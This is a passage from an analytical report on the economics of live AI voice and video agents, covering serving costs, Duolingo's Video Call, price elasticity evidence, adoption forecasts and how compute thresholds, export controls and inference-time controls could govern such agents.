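| American company with an offshore contractor | $15.00 | $6.65 | None |
| Filipino company with its own staff | $4.50 | $6.65 | Nearly half, counting failed calls |
| $20 subscription, ten minutes a day | $4.00 | $3.00 | None |
| $20 subscription, an hour a day | $0.67 | $3.00 | 4.5-fold |
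| Advertising at Meta's average, an hour a day | $0.13 | $3.00 | About 22-fold |

If inference costs fell tenfold, serving the heavy subscriber would cost $9 a month, and the operator would keep some of the subscription fee. Advertising revenue at Meta's worldwide average per user would still cover less than half of that cost.

### Duolingo's video calls

Duolingo, the language-learning app, is the clearest example of a company that held back a live feature because of its cost and then released it more widely. In Video Call, a learner has a spoken conversation with a cartoon character called Lily. The chief executive, Luis von Ahn, told investors in August 2026 that each call cost about 30 cents when the team first built the feature, so Duolingo put it in Max, its most expensive plan. By August a call cost under a cent, mainly because the company had moved to open models, and von Ahn said,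 "we don't see a loss in quality" (The Motley Fool's *Duolingo (DUOL) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026)).

Calls at 30 cents each were too expensive for Duolingo because a learner who made one a day would have cost it $9 a month, more than the average subscriber paid. According to Duolingo's *shareholder letter Q2 2026* (2026), the company took in $250.3 million from subscriptions in the second quarter and had 12.7 million paying subscribers at the end of it, or about $6.60 a month each. At one cent a call, a daily caller costs 30 cents a month, less than 5% of that.

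In February, Sriram and Rooprai reported for Reuters that Duolingo's Video Call had become more than ten times cheaper and that the company would add it to Super, its ordinary paid plan. By August, most new Super subscribers had it. In November, the company said it was closing its Max plan (Sanders, 2026, *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). Video Call can reach about ten times as many people through Super as it did through Max, and Duolingo's tests suggested that the change helps revenue.

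This is good evidence that serving cost was the limit. The feature already worked, learners liked it, and the company said from the start that it would expand access if the cost came down. The cost then fell at least thirtyfold in about two years, in line with the faster estimates of price declines for text models. It fell even during the 2026 chip shortage, so a company with modest computing needs could still get computing cheaply.

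A tutor is an easy case, though. Lily doesn't change a database or look up a stranger's account, and a learner who gets an odd reply loses very little. Calls are also short. At less than 20 cents an hour, a three-minute call costs Duolingo less than a cent, while the same call on GPT-Live would cost 15 cents. A clinic might not be able to use such a cheap model for its bookings.

Free users still bring in too little revenue to cover Video Call. Duolingo earned $38.8 million outside subscriptions in the quarter, or 10 cents a month for each of its roughly 128 million non-subscribers. That includes English test fees and in-app purchases, so advertising alone brings in less. At a cent a call, ten calls a month would use up the full 10 cents. In February the company planned to give free users more AI speaking tools, but Video Call remains a paid feature.

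### How buyers respond to lower prices

Economists measure how use responds to price as an elasticity, the percentage by which use changes when the price rises by 1%. At an elasticity of −1, a price cut leaves total spending unchanged, and if the response is stronger, a cut raises it. Some people in the AI industry expect this and call it the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. Nobody seems to have published an elasticity for live voice, so the evidence comes from text.

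The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) sorted a million exchanges between Claude and business customers' software from August 2025 into standard occupational tasks, then compared each task's cost with its frequency. Overall, more expensive tasks were more common. Computing and mathematical work cost over 50% more per task than sales work but still dominated use. Among tasks with the same type of occupation and the same division of work between people and Claude, a task that cost 1% more appeared 0.29% less often. If that held for large price changes, a tenfold price cut would only about double use.

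That preliminary estimate compares different tasks at one point in time, and it covers only tasks that people already pay to have Claude do. A companion app that never launched because of the price doesn't appear in the data, so the method probably misses the uses that cost rules out.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses actual prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models. Many companies host the same downloadable model there at different prices, which allows a comparison of its use across hosts with quality held constant. Across 32,539 daily observations, the simplest comparison gave a price elasticity of −0.55. The estimate was −1.08 after allowing for differences between models, and −1.11 when comparing only hosts of the same model on the same day.

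Part of that response is developers switching hosts, which doesn't increase total use. OpenRouter also sends some traffic to cheaper hosts automatically. Demirer and colleagues therefore think that market-wide demand responds to price much less than the −1.11 estimate implies, at least in the short run. They add that companies take time to decide whether to use AI at all, so years of falling prices may have effects that can't be measured from daily price changes. These buyers also care about more than price. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet they handled only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter at the end of 2025.

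In the summer of 2026, OpenAI made a much larger change, cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% and Terra, the mid-range version, by 20%. It did not change the price of Sol, the most powerful version. Customers had lately seemed "much more interested in price", according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). A temporary half-price offer through OpenRouter brought the total discounts to 90% for Luna and 60% for Terra.

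Daily use of two discounted models, Luna and Terra, rose 13.8-fold and 5.6-fold, compared with 1.1-fold for Sol, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Spending on Luna must have risen by roughly 40%, and spending on Terra must have more than doubled. But about three-quarters of the market share they gained came from other companies' models. About 32% of customers kept using the discounted models in the six days after the offer ended, though OpenAI's own price cuts remained in force, so Luna was still far cheaper than in early July.

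A similar cut in the price of GPT-Live would probably win OpenAI many customers from Google and xAI within weeks, but it would add far fewer new session-hours, since most of those customers would already be running voice agents.

Developers find new uses for cheap models over time. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes demand as inelastic overall, with businesses paying high prices for important work. It also found that developers built very cheap models into many more tasks, so total use of those models rose sharply. Some of the extra use goes into doing each job more thoroughly. Coding agents went from 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, although its estimates can't show how much of that rise was due to lower prices. The voice part of a live agent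 has less room to grow this way, because a patient calling to move an appointment doesn't want a longer call.

### When cost ruled out most automation

Computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, is an earlier case in which cost, not ability, kept most automation from happening. In 2024 Maja Svanberg and colleagues at MIT studied which visual tasks American businesses would save money by automating, assuming that a system could do them well enough. Only 23% of the wages paid for visual tasks went to tasks worth automating. In one example, a small bakery has five bakers who spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, much less than the cost of building and maintaining the system.

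The case supports the view that cost can hold back a technology that works. But the bakery's problem was mainly the cost of developing a system for one small business, which is closer to the cost of installing a phone agent than to the per-minute price of GPT-Live. A general-purpose model removes much of the development work, but someone still has to connect and test the agent.

If installation costs a clinic $20,000 and the strong agent saves $2.35 per call, as in the American example, a clinic with 20 booking calls a day, 250 days a year, recovers its money in about 20 months. A clinic with five calls a day takes almost seven years. Free computing, voice and phone service would shorten the busier clinic's payback time to about 17 months, and halving the installation cost would shorten it to 10.

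## What this means for forecasts of AI adoption

Forecasts of AI usually give only the date when some model can first do a task, which this section calls the ability date. Forecasts of adoption also need a price date, when a model can do the task at a price buyers accept, and a capacity date, when there are enough chips to serve everyone who wants the service at that price. Serving cost largely determines the price date. It also affects the capacity date, because a model that is cheap to run usually serves more people per chip.

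The ability, price and capacity dates can be years apart. An American call centre has already passed all three for simple calls, since today's agents would save it money and voice needs only a modest share of the world's chips. A free companion funded by advertising has passed the ability date but not the price date. Live generated video for a billion people is probably years from its capacity date. Adoption comes later than all three dates because, for example, a clinic still has to connect the agent to its appointment diary and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

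### From the first working model to an acceptable price

Suppose a service costs P when a model can first provide it, and the price falls by a factor of r each year. After n years the price is P divided by r multiplied by itself n times. Setting that equal to T, the price buyers accept, gives the lag between the ability date and the price date:

years = ln(P/T) / ln(r)

If an hour of service costs $30 at first and buyers will pay $0.30, the price has to fall a hundredfold. That takes 2.0 years if the price falls tenfold each year and 2.9 years if it falls fivefold each year.

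| Service | Fall in price needed | Years at 10 times a year | Years at 5 times | Years at 1.7 times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The $30 example | 100-fold | 2.0 | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| GPT-Live for a $20 subscriber who talks an hour a day | 4.5-fold | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| GPT-Live paid for by advertising | 22-fold | 1.3 | 1.9 | 5.8 |

The slowest rate is about what Zhu found for text, and close to that of OpenAI's best voice models, whose price fell about threefold in two years. At that rate, a free voice companion might not pay for itself until the early 2030s.

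Duolingo decided to add Video Call to its ordinary paid plan roughly a year and a half after launching the feature. The cost of running it fell tenfold over that time, or about fivefold a year. This was much faster than the fall in OpenAI's voice prices, mainly because Duolingo switched to open models.

Moderate errors in P and T have little effect on the price date. If buyers will pay only half as much as expected, the date comes 0.3 years later when prices fall tenfold a year. An error in r shifts the date much more, as the last column shows. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks exaggerate r, because small models trained to imitate large ones do disproportionately well on them.

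### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that costs fall steadily, but a compute shortage interrupts that fall. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30% that year. If better models and software cut costs threefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, and chips also give 49% more computing per dollar each year, costs fall 4.5-fold a year and the $30 service reaches 30 cents in about three years. If chip rents instead rose 30% every year, costs would fall only 2.3-fold a year and reaching 30 cents would take five and a half years. Rents have recently started to come down, so a long run of increases looks unlikely, but each year that the price of the service stays flat still delays the 30-cent date by a year.

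Sellers can also keep the savings. If their profit margin rises from 40% to 70% while the cost of running the service stays the same, the price doubles.

Buyers who insist on the newest model, as many operators of phone agents do, don't benefit from the fall in price. For them r is close to 1, so ln(r) is close to zero and the formula gives an implausibly long lag. Their price date depends on when they stop upgrading, which the formula can't predict.

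Agents may also cost more than people on long tasks. *Agent Economics* (2026), a short model posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that an agent's cost per success grows exponentially with task length, while a person's cost grows in proportion to it. In a simple version, the agent's chance of success halves with every extra h hours of work, and it starts again after a failure. If the agent costs c an hour and a person costs w, the agent is cheaper only on tasks shorter than h × log₂(w/c) hours.

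If h is one hour and the agent costs a hundredth as much per hour as the person, the limit is 6.6 hours. Cutting the agent's price tenfold raises the limit to 10 hours, and doubling h raises it to 13.3. Improving reliability therefore helps more than cutting prices, though the gain from a price cut is not negligible. The assumption is too pessimistic for agents that can check their work and resume after a mistake. It matters little for a five-minute call, which an operator would hand to a person after one failure.

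### How published forecasts treat inference

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has AI taking over AI research during 2027. In Romeo Dean's compute forecast for the scenario, the share of the leading company's chips that serves customers falls from 33% in 2024 to 28% in 2026 and 13% at the end of 2027. The share used for research experiments rises from 4% to 35%. Running the AI researchers takes only 6%, because running more of them would leave too few chips for their experiments. Dean calls these shares a best guess.

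The total grows so fast that customers still get more chips, about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 compared with 75,000 in 2024. That would be enough to run a voice service for a billion people only if the serving software were efficient. The same was true of OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

Dean forecast that 30% of the leading company's computing would go to customers in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI was using about 44% of its computing to run models that autumn. The categories differ slightly, but Patel's figure of 40% for the leading labs also suggests that Dean's forecast was too low.

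The AI Futures Project's later work includes a compute limit in the definition of each milestone. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), an "Automated Coder" has to replace a lab's programmers while using no more than 5% of the lab's computing. An AI that needs more than that doesn't count, so the forecast date depends partly on when the cost of running such an AI falls far enough.

For general work, the same model distinguishes between what AI can do and how much of that work it can do at once. The milestone for AI that matches top experts requires a system that can do 95% of American remote jobs, but not all at the same time. The system only has to be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing. One that only just qualified would need five times all the AI computing in the United States to do all of them at once. If capacity grew 2.5-fold to 3.4-fold a year, reaching that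 level would take another 1.3 to 1.8 years, or less if the system came to need less computing in the meantime. A forecast that treats the milestone as the date when remote workers lose their jobs would be too early by at least that much.

In the latest revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) add a method that extrapolates the leading company's revenue from the ability of its models. They estimate that events are moving at 70% to 90% of the speed of *AI 2027*. They acknowledge that the revenue method leaves out the share of computing that goes to inference and the margin on it. Both matter for estimating adoption from revenue. For instance, a higher margin raises revenue without adding session-hours.

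Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model in which a single well-meaning planner runs the economy. At every moment the planner divides computing between training better models, which widens the range of tasks AI can do, and running existing ones, which adds "digital workers" to tasks already automated. Building more chips quickly costs extra. *GATE* leaves out rival companies, profit margins, usage caps and buyers' dislike of talking to machines, so it predicts close to the fastest adoption that the technology allows.

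GATE does limit the gains from phone agents in one way. It treats tasks as complements, so more of one can't fully make up for a lack of another. A clinic with free phone agents, for example, gets more done only until it runs out of nurses and appointments. Suppose AI automates a fifth of all tasks and digital workers become unlimited and free. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, a value chosen here for illustration, the economy's effective labour rises by 56% if people move smoothly to the remaining tasks, and by 25% if they can't move at all.

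In the model, every automated task also runs on the newest AI. The team at Epoch AI expects this simplification to make little difference to their results, but it would badly distort a forecast for live agents, whose operators save most by using small models.

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated how much human work OpenAI's chips could do, on the tasks that AI could handle at the time. It used OpenAI's computing and message traffic to estimate an output of about 19 trillion tokens a day, then divided that by the number of tokens in a human working day. Counting human thought at 380 words a minute gives about 240,000 tokens per working day, which implies 80 million workers. Counting the tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks that take people an hour gives 0.8 million to 8 million tokens, which implies 2.4 million to 24 million workers. The combined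 estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

The range is much narrower for live conversation, because an hour of conversation takes an hour whether a person or an AI does the talking. OpenAI had roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents running models at the time. At eight to 100 sessions per chip, they could have supported 4 million to 48 million simultaneous conversations.

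In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord argues that the delay between AI agents becoming able to do a task and becoming affordable for it is growing. He uses a chart from METR, which measures the length of software tasks agents can complete by how long the tasks would take a person. The chart plots that length against the agent's budget, and Ord divides the budget by the length to get a cost per hour of human work replaced. At their cheapest, the agents ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, but they cost far more near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, the same as a human engineer, while o3 reached $350 an hour.

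Ord found that agents able to do longer tasks tended to cost more per hour, which he calls "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially. Under the lag formula, if the hourly cost of the newest agents tripled every year and the price of each ability then fell tenfold a year, the lag would grow by about half a year every year. Affordable abilities would advance about two-thirds as fast as the headline trend.

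The evidence for that rise is weak. Ord notes that the chart covers few models and may overstate OpenAI's costs, since METR estimated them from the prices of an older model. His method also divides an agent's spending limit per task by the task length at which it succeeds half the time. That limit has to cover the longest tasks the agent completes, so it exceeds the cost of a typical task. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 cost $1 to $10 for an hour of debugging.

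Live voice has become cheaper so far. An hour with OpenAI's best voice model costs less than it did in 2024, even though the model can do much more.

### Forecasts of everyday use

The closest thing to a forecast for live consumer agents is one for AI companions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect 10% of American adults to use one daily by 2027 and 30% by 2040, while the public expects 20% by 2040. Some of these daily users may only type, and nobody seems to have published a forecast of session-hours.

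The experts' numbers imply that daily use will grow by less than 9% a year after 2027. Price can't explain such slow growth, because even if it fell only 40% a year, an hour of voice that costs $3 today would cost well under a cent by 2040. A shortage of chips can't explain it either. At eight sessions per chip, 30% of American adults talking for half an hour a day would need about half a million chips, a little over 1% of those now running. So the experts must expect, at least implicitly, that most people won't want a companion or won't want one every day.

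The 2027 figure can't be checked yet, and the surveys so far don't measure daily companion use. In May 2026, Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* found that 27% of American adults who use the internet use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. That is far above 10%, but it isn't a count of daily companion users. Forrester's *The State Of GenAI And Consumers For 2026* reported that 12% of online adults in the United States and Britain saw AI tools as a friend or companion, and predicted a "massive surge" in 2026. Although the year is nearly over, that prediction can't be checked because it gave no number.

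The *AI 2027* scenario made predictions precise enough to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that computing was mostly on schedule and that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. The scenario also correctly predicted that AI personal assistants would struggle to find wide use in 2025 while coding agents began to change programmers' work. Both drew on the same pool of chips, so a shortage alone doesn't explain why only coding agents took off. Coding agents also saved programmers hours, which consumer assistants didn't do for people using them for tasks such as ordering food.

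### Signs to watch

The three views on what limits live agents make different predictions for the next year or two.

| What happens | If serving cost and chips set the pace | If costs fall too fast to matter for long | If ability and acceptance set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's price for a minute of voice | Stays near 5 cents while chips are scarce | Falls below a cent by late 2028 | Could go either way |
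| OpenAI lifts the cap on free voice | Only after chips become plentiful, and talking time jumps | By the end of 2027, and talking time jumps | Talking time hardly changes |
| A supplier halves the price of an unchanged model | Total session-hours rise a lot | Total session-hours rise, and keep rising with further cuts | Customers switch supplier and the total barely moves |
| A much more reliable model arrives at the same price | Little change in use | Little change in use | Use rises sharply |

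If prices fell for a year and use did not grow, that would be strong evidence that agents' ability and people's acceptance of them set the pace of adoption. The comparison should follow the same model throughout, because companies tend to cut prices and release better models at about the same time. It should also measure use in total hours across suppliers, not by the number of users.

If chip rents keep falling and ChatGPT's Live mode still has no camera by the summer of 2027, a lack of chips is probably not the reason. Gemini 3.8 Flash's price will double on 1 January while the model stays the same, which will be a small test of how buyers respond to price. Developers who use it as a backend can easily switch to another model, so a drop in its traffic would mean little, but a drop in their total traffic across all models would show that price matters to them.

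In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) began a series of estimates of how much computing five leading developers use for research, training and inference. If the share used for inference falls while free voice use stays capped, that would support Patel's argument that the labs put research ahead of low-paying customers. If the share rises and the caps remain, the more likely reason for them is that voice is expensive to serve or that they help sell subscriptions.

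Call centres offer a cleaner test of whether cost is limiting adoption. Staff in Ohio and Manila often answer the same American callers in the same language, so an agent's ability and the callers' patience with it are much the same in both places, but wages are far lower in Manila. If companies automate the Ohio calls quickly and leave the Manila calls to people, cost is holding agents back where labour is cheap. If little changes in either place by the end of 2027, chip prices are probably not what is holding agents back.

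## What this means for governing AI through compute

Governments that want some control over AI often start with computing power because they can count it, an approach policy researchers call compute governance. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, only a few companies can make them, and a government can block their sale. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) compares this narrow supply chain with uranium enrichment, which states watch for the same reason.

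Compute governance includes training-compute thresholds, which put extra duties on developers of models that took more than a set number of operations to train, and export controls, which limit the chips a country can buy. Other rules require cloud companies to report what their customers do with rented chips. Officials wrote most of these rules with training in mind, but a popular live agent can use more computing in its first few days of service than its developer used to train it.

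### The European threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

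These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates the models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect.

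The threshold dates from 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), published in April, predicted that tens of models would pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the European Commission hadn't committed to one. The Commission can change the figure without a new law, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the threshold as "currently under review".

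In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A California law that took effect in January 2026 uses the same threshold to determine which developers must publish safety plans. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European, American and British approaches and found that none of them imposes a duty based on the computing a model uses once it is in service.

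### Small models with millions of users

A live agent's voice model can easily stay below the European training-compute threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a formula that estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The voice model in Jarvis has nine billion parameters. By this formula, training a model of that size on 36 trillion tokens, the most in any of the Commission's examples, would take about 1.9 × 10^24 operations, or about a fifth of the threshold.

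Distillation makes it even easier to stay under a compute threshold. A developer who trains a small model to imitate a large one must count the compute used to generate the large model's sample answers, unless those answers are public, but not the compute used to train the large model.

The result also depends on how a company builds its voice model. The Commission treats everything a developer makes from one large training run as the same model. If OpenAI adapted GPT-Live from a model above the compute threshold, GPT-Live would have the same duties as that model, but if OpenAI trained it separately, it would be judged on its own training compute. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these OpenAI did.

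These rules don't cover two of the three models in a cascade. The Commission doesn't count a model that can only transcribe speech, or only read text aloud, as general-purpose, even if training it took 10^24 operations. Only the language model could be covered, and a clinic that books appointments can use a small one.

The AI Act does offer a way to regulate a small model that many people use. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models, and one of the criteria is reach. The law presumes a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research arm, has proposed a way to measure reach by the number of people who use a model. It reasons that some harms, such as those from a model's biases, grow with use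 even if the model is far from the frontier. The proposal appeared in one of six reports on the AI Act that the centre published in October 2025, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

A successful supplier of phone agents could have 10,000 business customers within a year or two. But the Commission would have to examine each such model separately, with a small staff that is also responsible for the most powerful ones. Nobody registers the users of a model that people download and run on their own phones, so it would be hard to establish how many people use it.

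### Ability that comes from use

Toby Ord objects that training thresholds can miss how capable a model is, however many people use it. A model often performs better when it spends more computing on each answer, for example by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and keeping the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) uses a rule of thumb in which a tenfold increase in computing per answer improves performance as much as a roughly fivefold increase in training. A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual computing per answer would then perform like one trained with about 600 times as many operations, or 6 × 10^26. Its training would be a tenth of the European threshold of 10^25, but it would perform like a model trained with about 60 times the threshold.

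Ord points out that the gains from extra computing have limits. Current methods stop improving after a certain amount of it, and they help most on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. But researchers have been raising those limits quickly.

Expensive inference also slows the spread of a powerful new model. A company that uses 100 times as much computing on each answer can run only a hundredth as many copies. For OpenAI in autumn 2025, that would have meant at most about 480,000 simultaneous live conversations instead of 48 million. Ord suggests that the first AI systems to match people at most work might cost more than the people they could replace. Governments and safety researchers would then have some time to study these systems before they changed the economy. Thieves would also gain less from stealing such a model, because they would still have to pay to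 run it.

Live agents can't exploit this kind of scaling as easily as other AI can. The voice model must respond too quickly to use it, and the backend's cost would rise quickly. GPT-6.1 Sol costs about 46 cents for an hour of conversation, so 100 times as much computing would cost $46, slightly more than an American call centre pays for an hour of a person's conversation. If serving costs fell a hundredfold, the cost limit would disappear, and running many attempts in parallel on the backend would add little delay. Training thresholds would then be a poor guide to what live agents could do.

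### Counting training and use together

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose a measure that includes both kinds of computing:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The weights a and b set how much each kind matters. Ord's rule of thumb would set a to 1 and b to 0.7. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call the measure imperfect but think it would stop policymakers from underestimating models that rely on heavy inference.

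A regulator would first have to decide what to count as inference compute. It could count the compute used for a single answer, but a voice agent would then score very low, however many people used it, because its replies are short.

The other option is to count the total compute for all users. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues estimate that a model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. A nine-billion-parameter voice model that processes 20 tokens per second would therefore use about 1.3 × 10^15 operations in an hour-long session. If a billion people talked to it for half an hour a day, it would use 6.5 × 10^23 operations a day. The running total would pass the model's training compute in three days and the European threshold of 10^25 operations in just over two weeks. This total mostly measures popularity, so it is useful for assessing harms that grow with the number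 of users but is a poor way to find unusually capable models.

Ord's more basic objection is that the existing thresholds regulate dangerous objects, while a threshold that included inference would regulate ways of using them. The same downloadable model could fall below the threshold in a clinic and above it in a laboratory that let it reason for a week. Ord considers adding a lower training threshold, such as 10^24 operations, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. That would still regulate the model itself, but officials would have to judge which models qualify.

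Even training compute is hard to verify. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that companies don't always track it, and that a developer can claim it spread the computing over several models or wasted much of it. One project trained a 32-billion-parameter model on computers scattered around the world, so there was no single large data centre to inspect. The Commission accepts a developer's own estimate if it is accurate to within 30%.

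*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies track when a customer's inference compute passes a set level above the compute used to train the model. It acknowledges that this would be more intrusive than monitoring training runs, because the cloud company would have to learn something about what the customer was doing. The threshold would also flag the wrong live agents. The tutor with a billion users would pass it within days, while a fraud ring using the same model for 10,000 five-minute calls a day would need nearly 5,000 years to match the training compute.

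### Chip supply as an unplanned brake

As long as serving cost limits the deployment of live agents, a chip shortage also limits the harm they can do at scale. This effect is unintended, and the shortage holds back the uses that earn the least, whether or not they are dangerous.

The cost of inference works better against dependence than against fraud. At OpenAI's developer price, a companion app loses money on the people who talk to it most, so its operator has a reason to discourage heavy use. A fraudster pays about 40 cents for a five-minute call, including the phone line. A thousand calls cost about $400, so the fraud makes a profit if one of them brings in $500.

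Falling costs will remove the limit on companion apps first. At the less than 20 cents an hour that Duolingo pays for its video calls, an hour of conversation a day would cost under $6 a month, so a company charging $20 a month would be willing to keep the user talking. Live video should stay expensive for longer because it needs many more chips.

Export controls impose the same constraint on individual countries. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The October 2023 rules restricted chips based on their arithmetic speed, not on how fast they read memory. Nvidia then designed the H20 for Chinese customers, with about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but memory about a fifth faster. The H20 was therefore weak for training but good for producing tokens, which depends heavily on memory speed.

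Washington stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and in December agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the faster H200. By late November 2026, new curbs were affecting Chinese companies that had been renting Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying some of the chips Washington allowed.

The effect of export controls on live agents depends on the software. China has received about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, which would be around 4 million of the H100-equivalents now running. At eight voice sessions per chip, all of them could give about 600 million people half an hour of conversation a day, with nothing left for other work. At 100 sessions per chip, an eighth of them could do the same for a billion people. For generated video at one chip per viewer, the whole supply would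 serve fewer than 80 million. Export controls could therefore keep live generated video from most of the Chinese public for years, but they limit voice agents only if operators run inefficient software or need the chips for something else.

Chinese companies have said they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In February 2025, DeepSeek stopped letting developers add credit to their accounts because it was short of server capacity. That November, Tencent told investors it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because of the limited supply of AI chips, and Alibaba said it couldn't install servers fast enough to keep up with customers' orders for computing. DeepSeek's new quotas for free users suggest that the shortage lasted into late 2026.

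These statements are good evidence that Chinese providers ran short of compute, but weaker evidence that export controls were the cause. Liang named the ban, and Tencent's explanation is consistent with it. But American companies, which face no such controls, also rationed their services in 2026. None of the Chinese statements were specifically about voice or video agents.

### Cloud companies and controls at the time of use

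Biden's order also required companies that rented out computing to report any cluster that could do more than 10^20 operations a second and had fast enough links between its machines, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes. Reaching that speed takes roughly 100,000 H100s. At 100 voice sessions per chip, a cluster just under the limit could give nearly 200 million people half an hour of conversation a day without anyone having to report it. This requirement lapsed with the rest of the order.

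Heim and Janet Egan proposed identity checks on cloud customers, like those banks carry out. Ansari points out that such checks work much better for training, where a few large customers book chips for months, than for inference, where programs send a constant stream of small requests. Ord adds that operators can spread inference over many sites, so monitoring the largest data centres would reveal less of it.

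Some controls can still work while a model is running. In a September 2026 paper, Ansari rated twenty measures that would monitor inference, verify reports about it or intervene in it. The ratings are based on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already offer their customers.

| Rating | Measures | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| Deployable now | 15 | Counting tokens per request, identifying customers, filtering output, limiting use, cutting off a customer |
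| Two to three years away | 2 | Proof from secure hardware that a particular model ran, logs of which parts of a model handled a request |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a stated model produced an answer, a certificate attached to every output |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the power used by each request |

Most of the measures rate well because the companies already use them for billing, security and managing demand. OpenAI, for instance, meters and limits the audio its customers process each minute. The measures that would let outsiders check the companies' claims about themselves are further from being practical. Mathematical proofs, in particular, currently take far too much computing to run alongside a leading model.

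"Deployable" means only that a commercial product exists, and the ratings involve some judgement. A second person rated seven of the twenty measures and agreed exactly with Ansari on five. Ansari also assessed how well each measure would withstand attempts to defeat it. Thirteen were adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state. None was adequate against a state that ran the models itself. People who retrain a downloaded model can remove its built-in safeguards, though checks that run outside the model may survive.

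Limits on use look like the easiest of these measures to apply to live agents. OpenAI caps voice use for free users, and a regulator could require a similar cap for a particular group, such as children using a companion app, without inspecting the model. Filtering is harder in speech than in text. A full-duplex agent starts to answer within a fraction of a second, so a filter has to either delay every reply or cut the agent off after the caller has heard part of the sentence.

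Monitoring also raises more serious privacy problems. Ansari compares inspecting individual requests to communications surveillance, and it is unclear how much inspection existing privacy laws allow. Monitoring a clinic's phone agent, for example, could expose patients' descriptions of their symptoms.

Controls at the time of use have the political advantage that more countries can apply them. Most countries have no leading AI developers and few large data centres, so they can do little about training. Ansari argues that much of the world has real influence only through rules on deployment. The Philippines, for example, can't set a training threshold that would constrain OpenAI, but it can decide what an agent may say to a caller in Manila. These controls cover only services run by the large commercial providers, however. A model on the user's own phone needs no cloud company, so no provider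 can meter, limit or disconnect it.

### Rules on use

Many of the harms people fear from live agents depend little on how much compute the agents use. A clinic's booking agent and a fraudster's agent imitating a grandson in trouble could run the same model on the same chip for the same five minutes, so counting operations would not distinguish them. A law against impersonating people to get money would apply only to the fraudster.

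Governments already have several rules of this kind, including the American rule requiring consent for calls with AI voices. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, as Clancy (2026) explained in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. The EU postponed other parts of the Act when it amended it in 2026. Most rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products start in August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline updated in October 2026. The Act's ban on AI that manipulates people in seriously harmful ways has applied since February 2025.

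Since January 2026, a California rule aimed at dependence has required operators of companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. The rule applies whether the model has one billion parameters or a trillion. An inspector can test compliance by opening the app and talking to it, which is much easier than auditing a training run.

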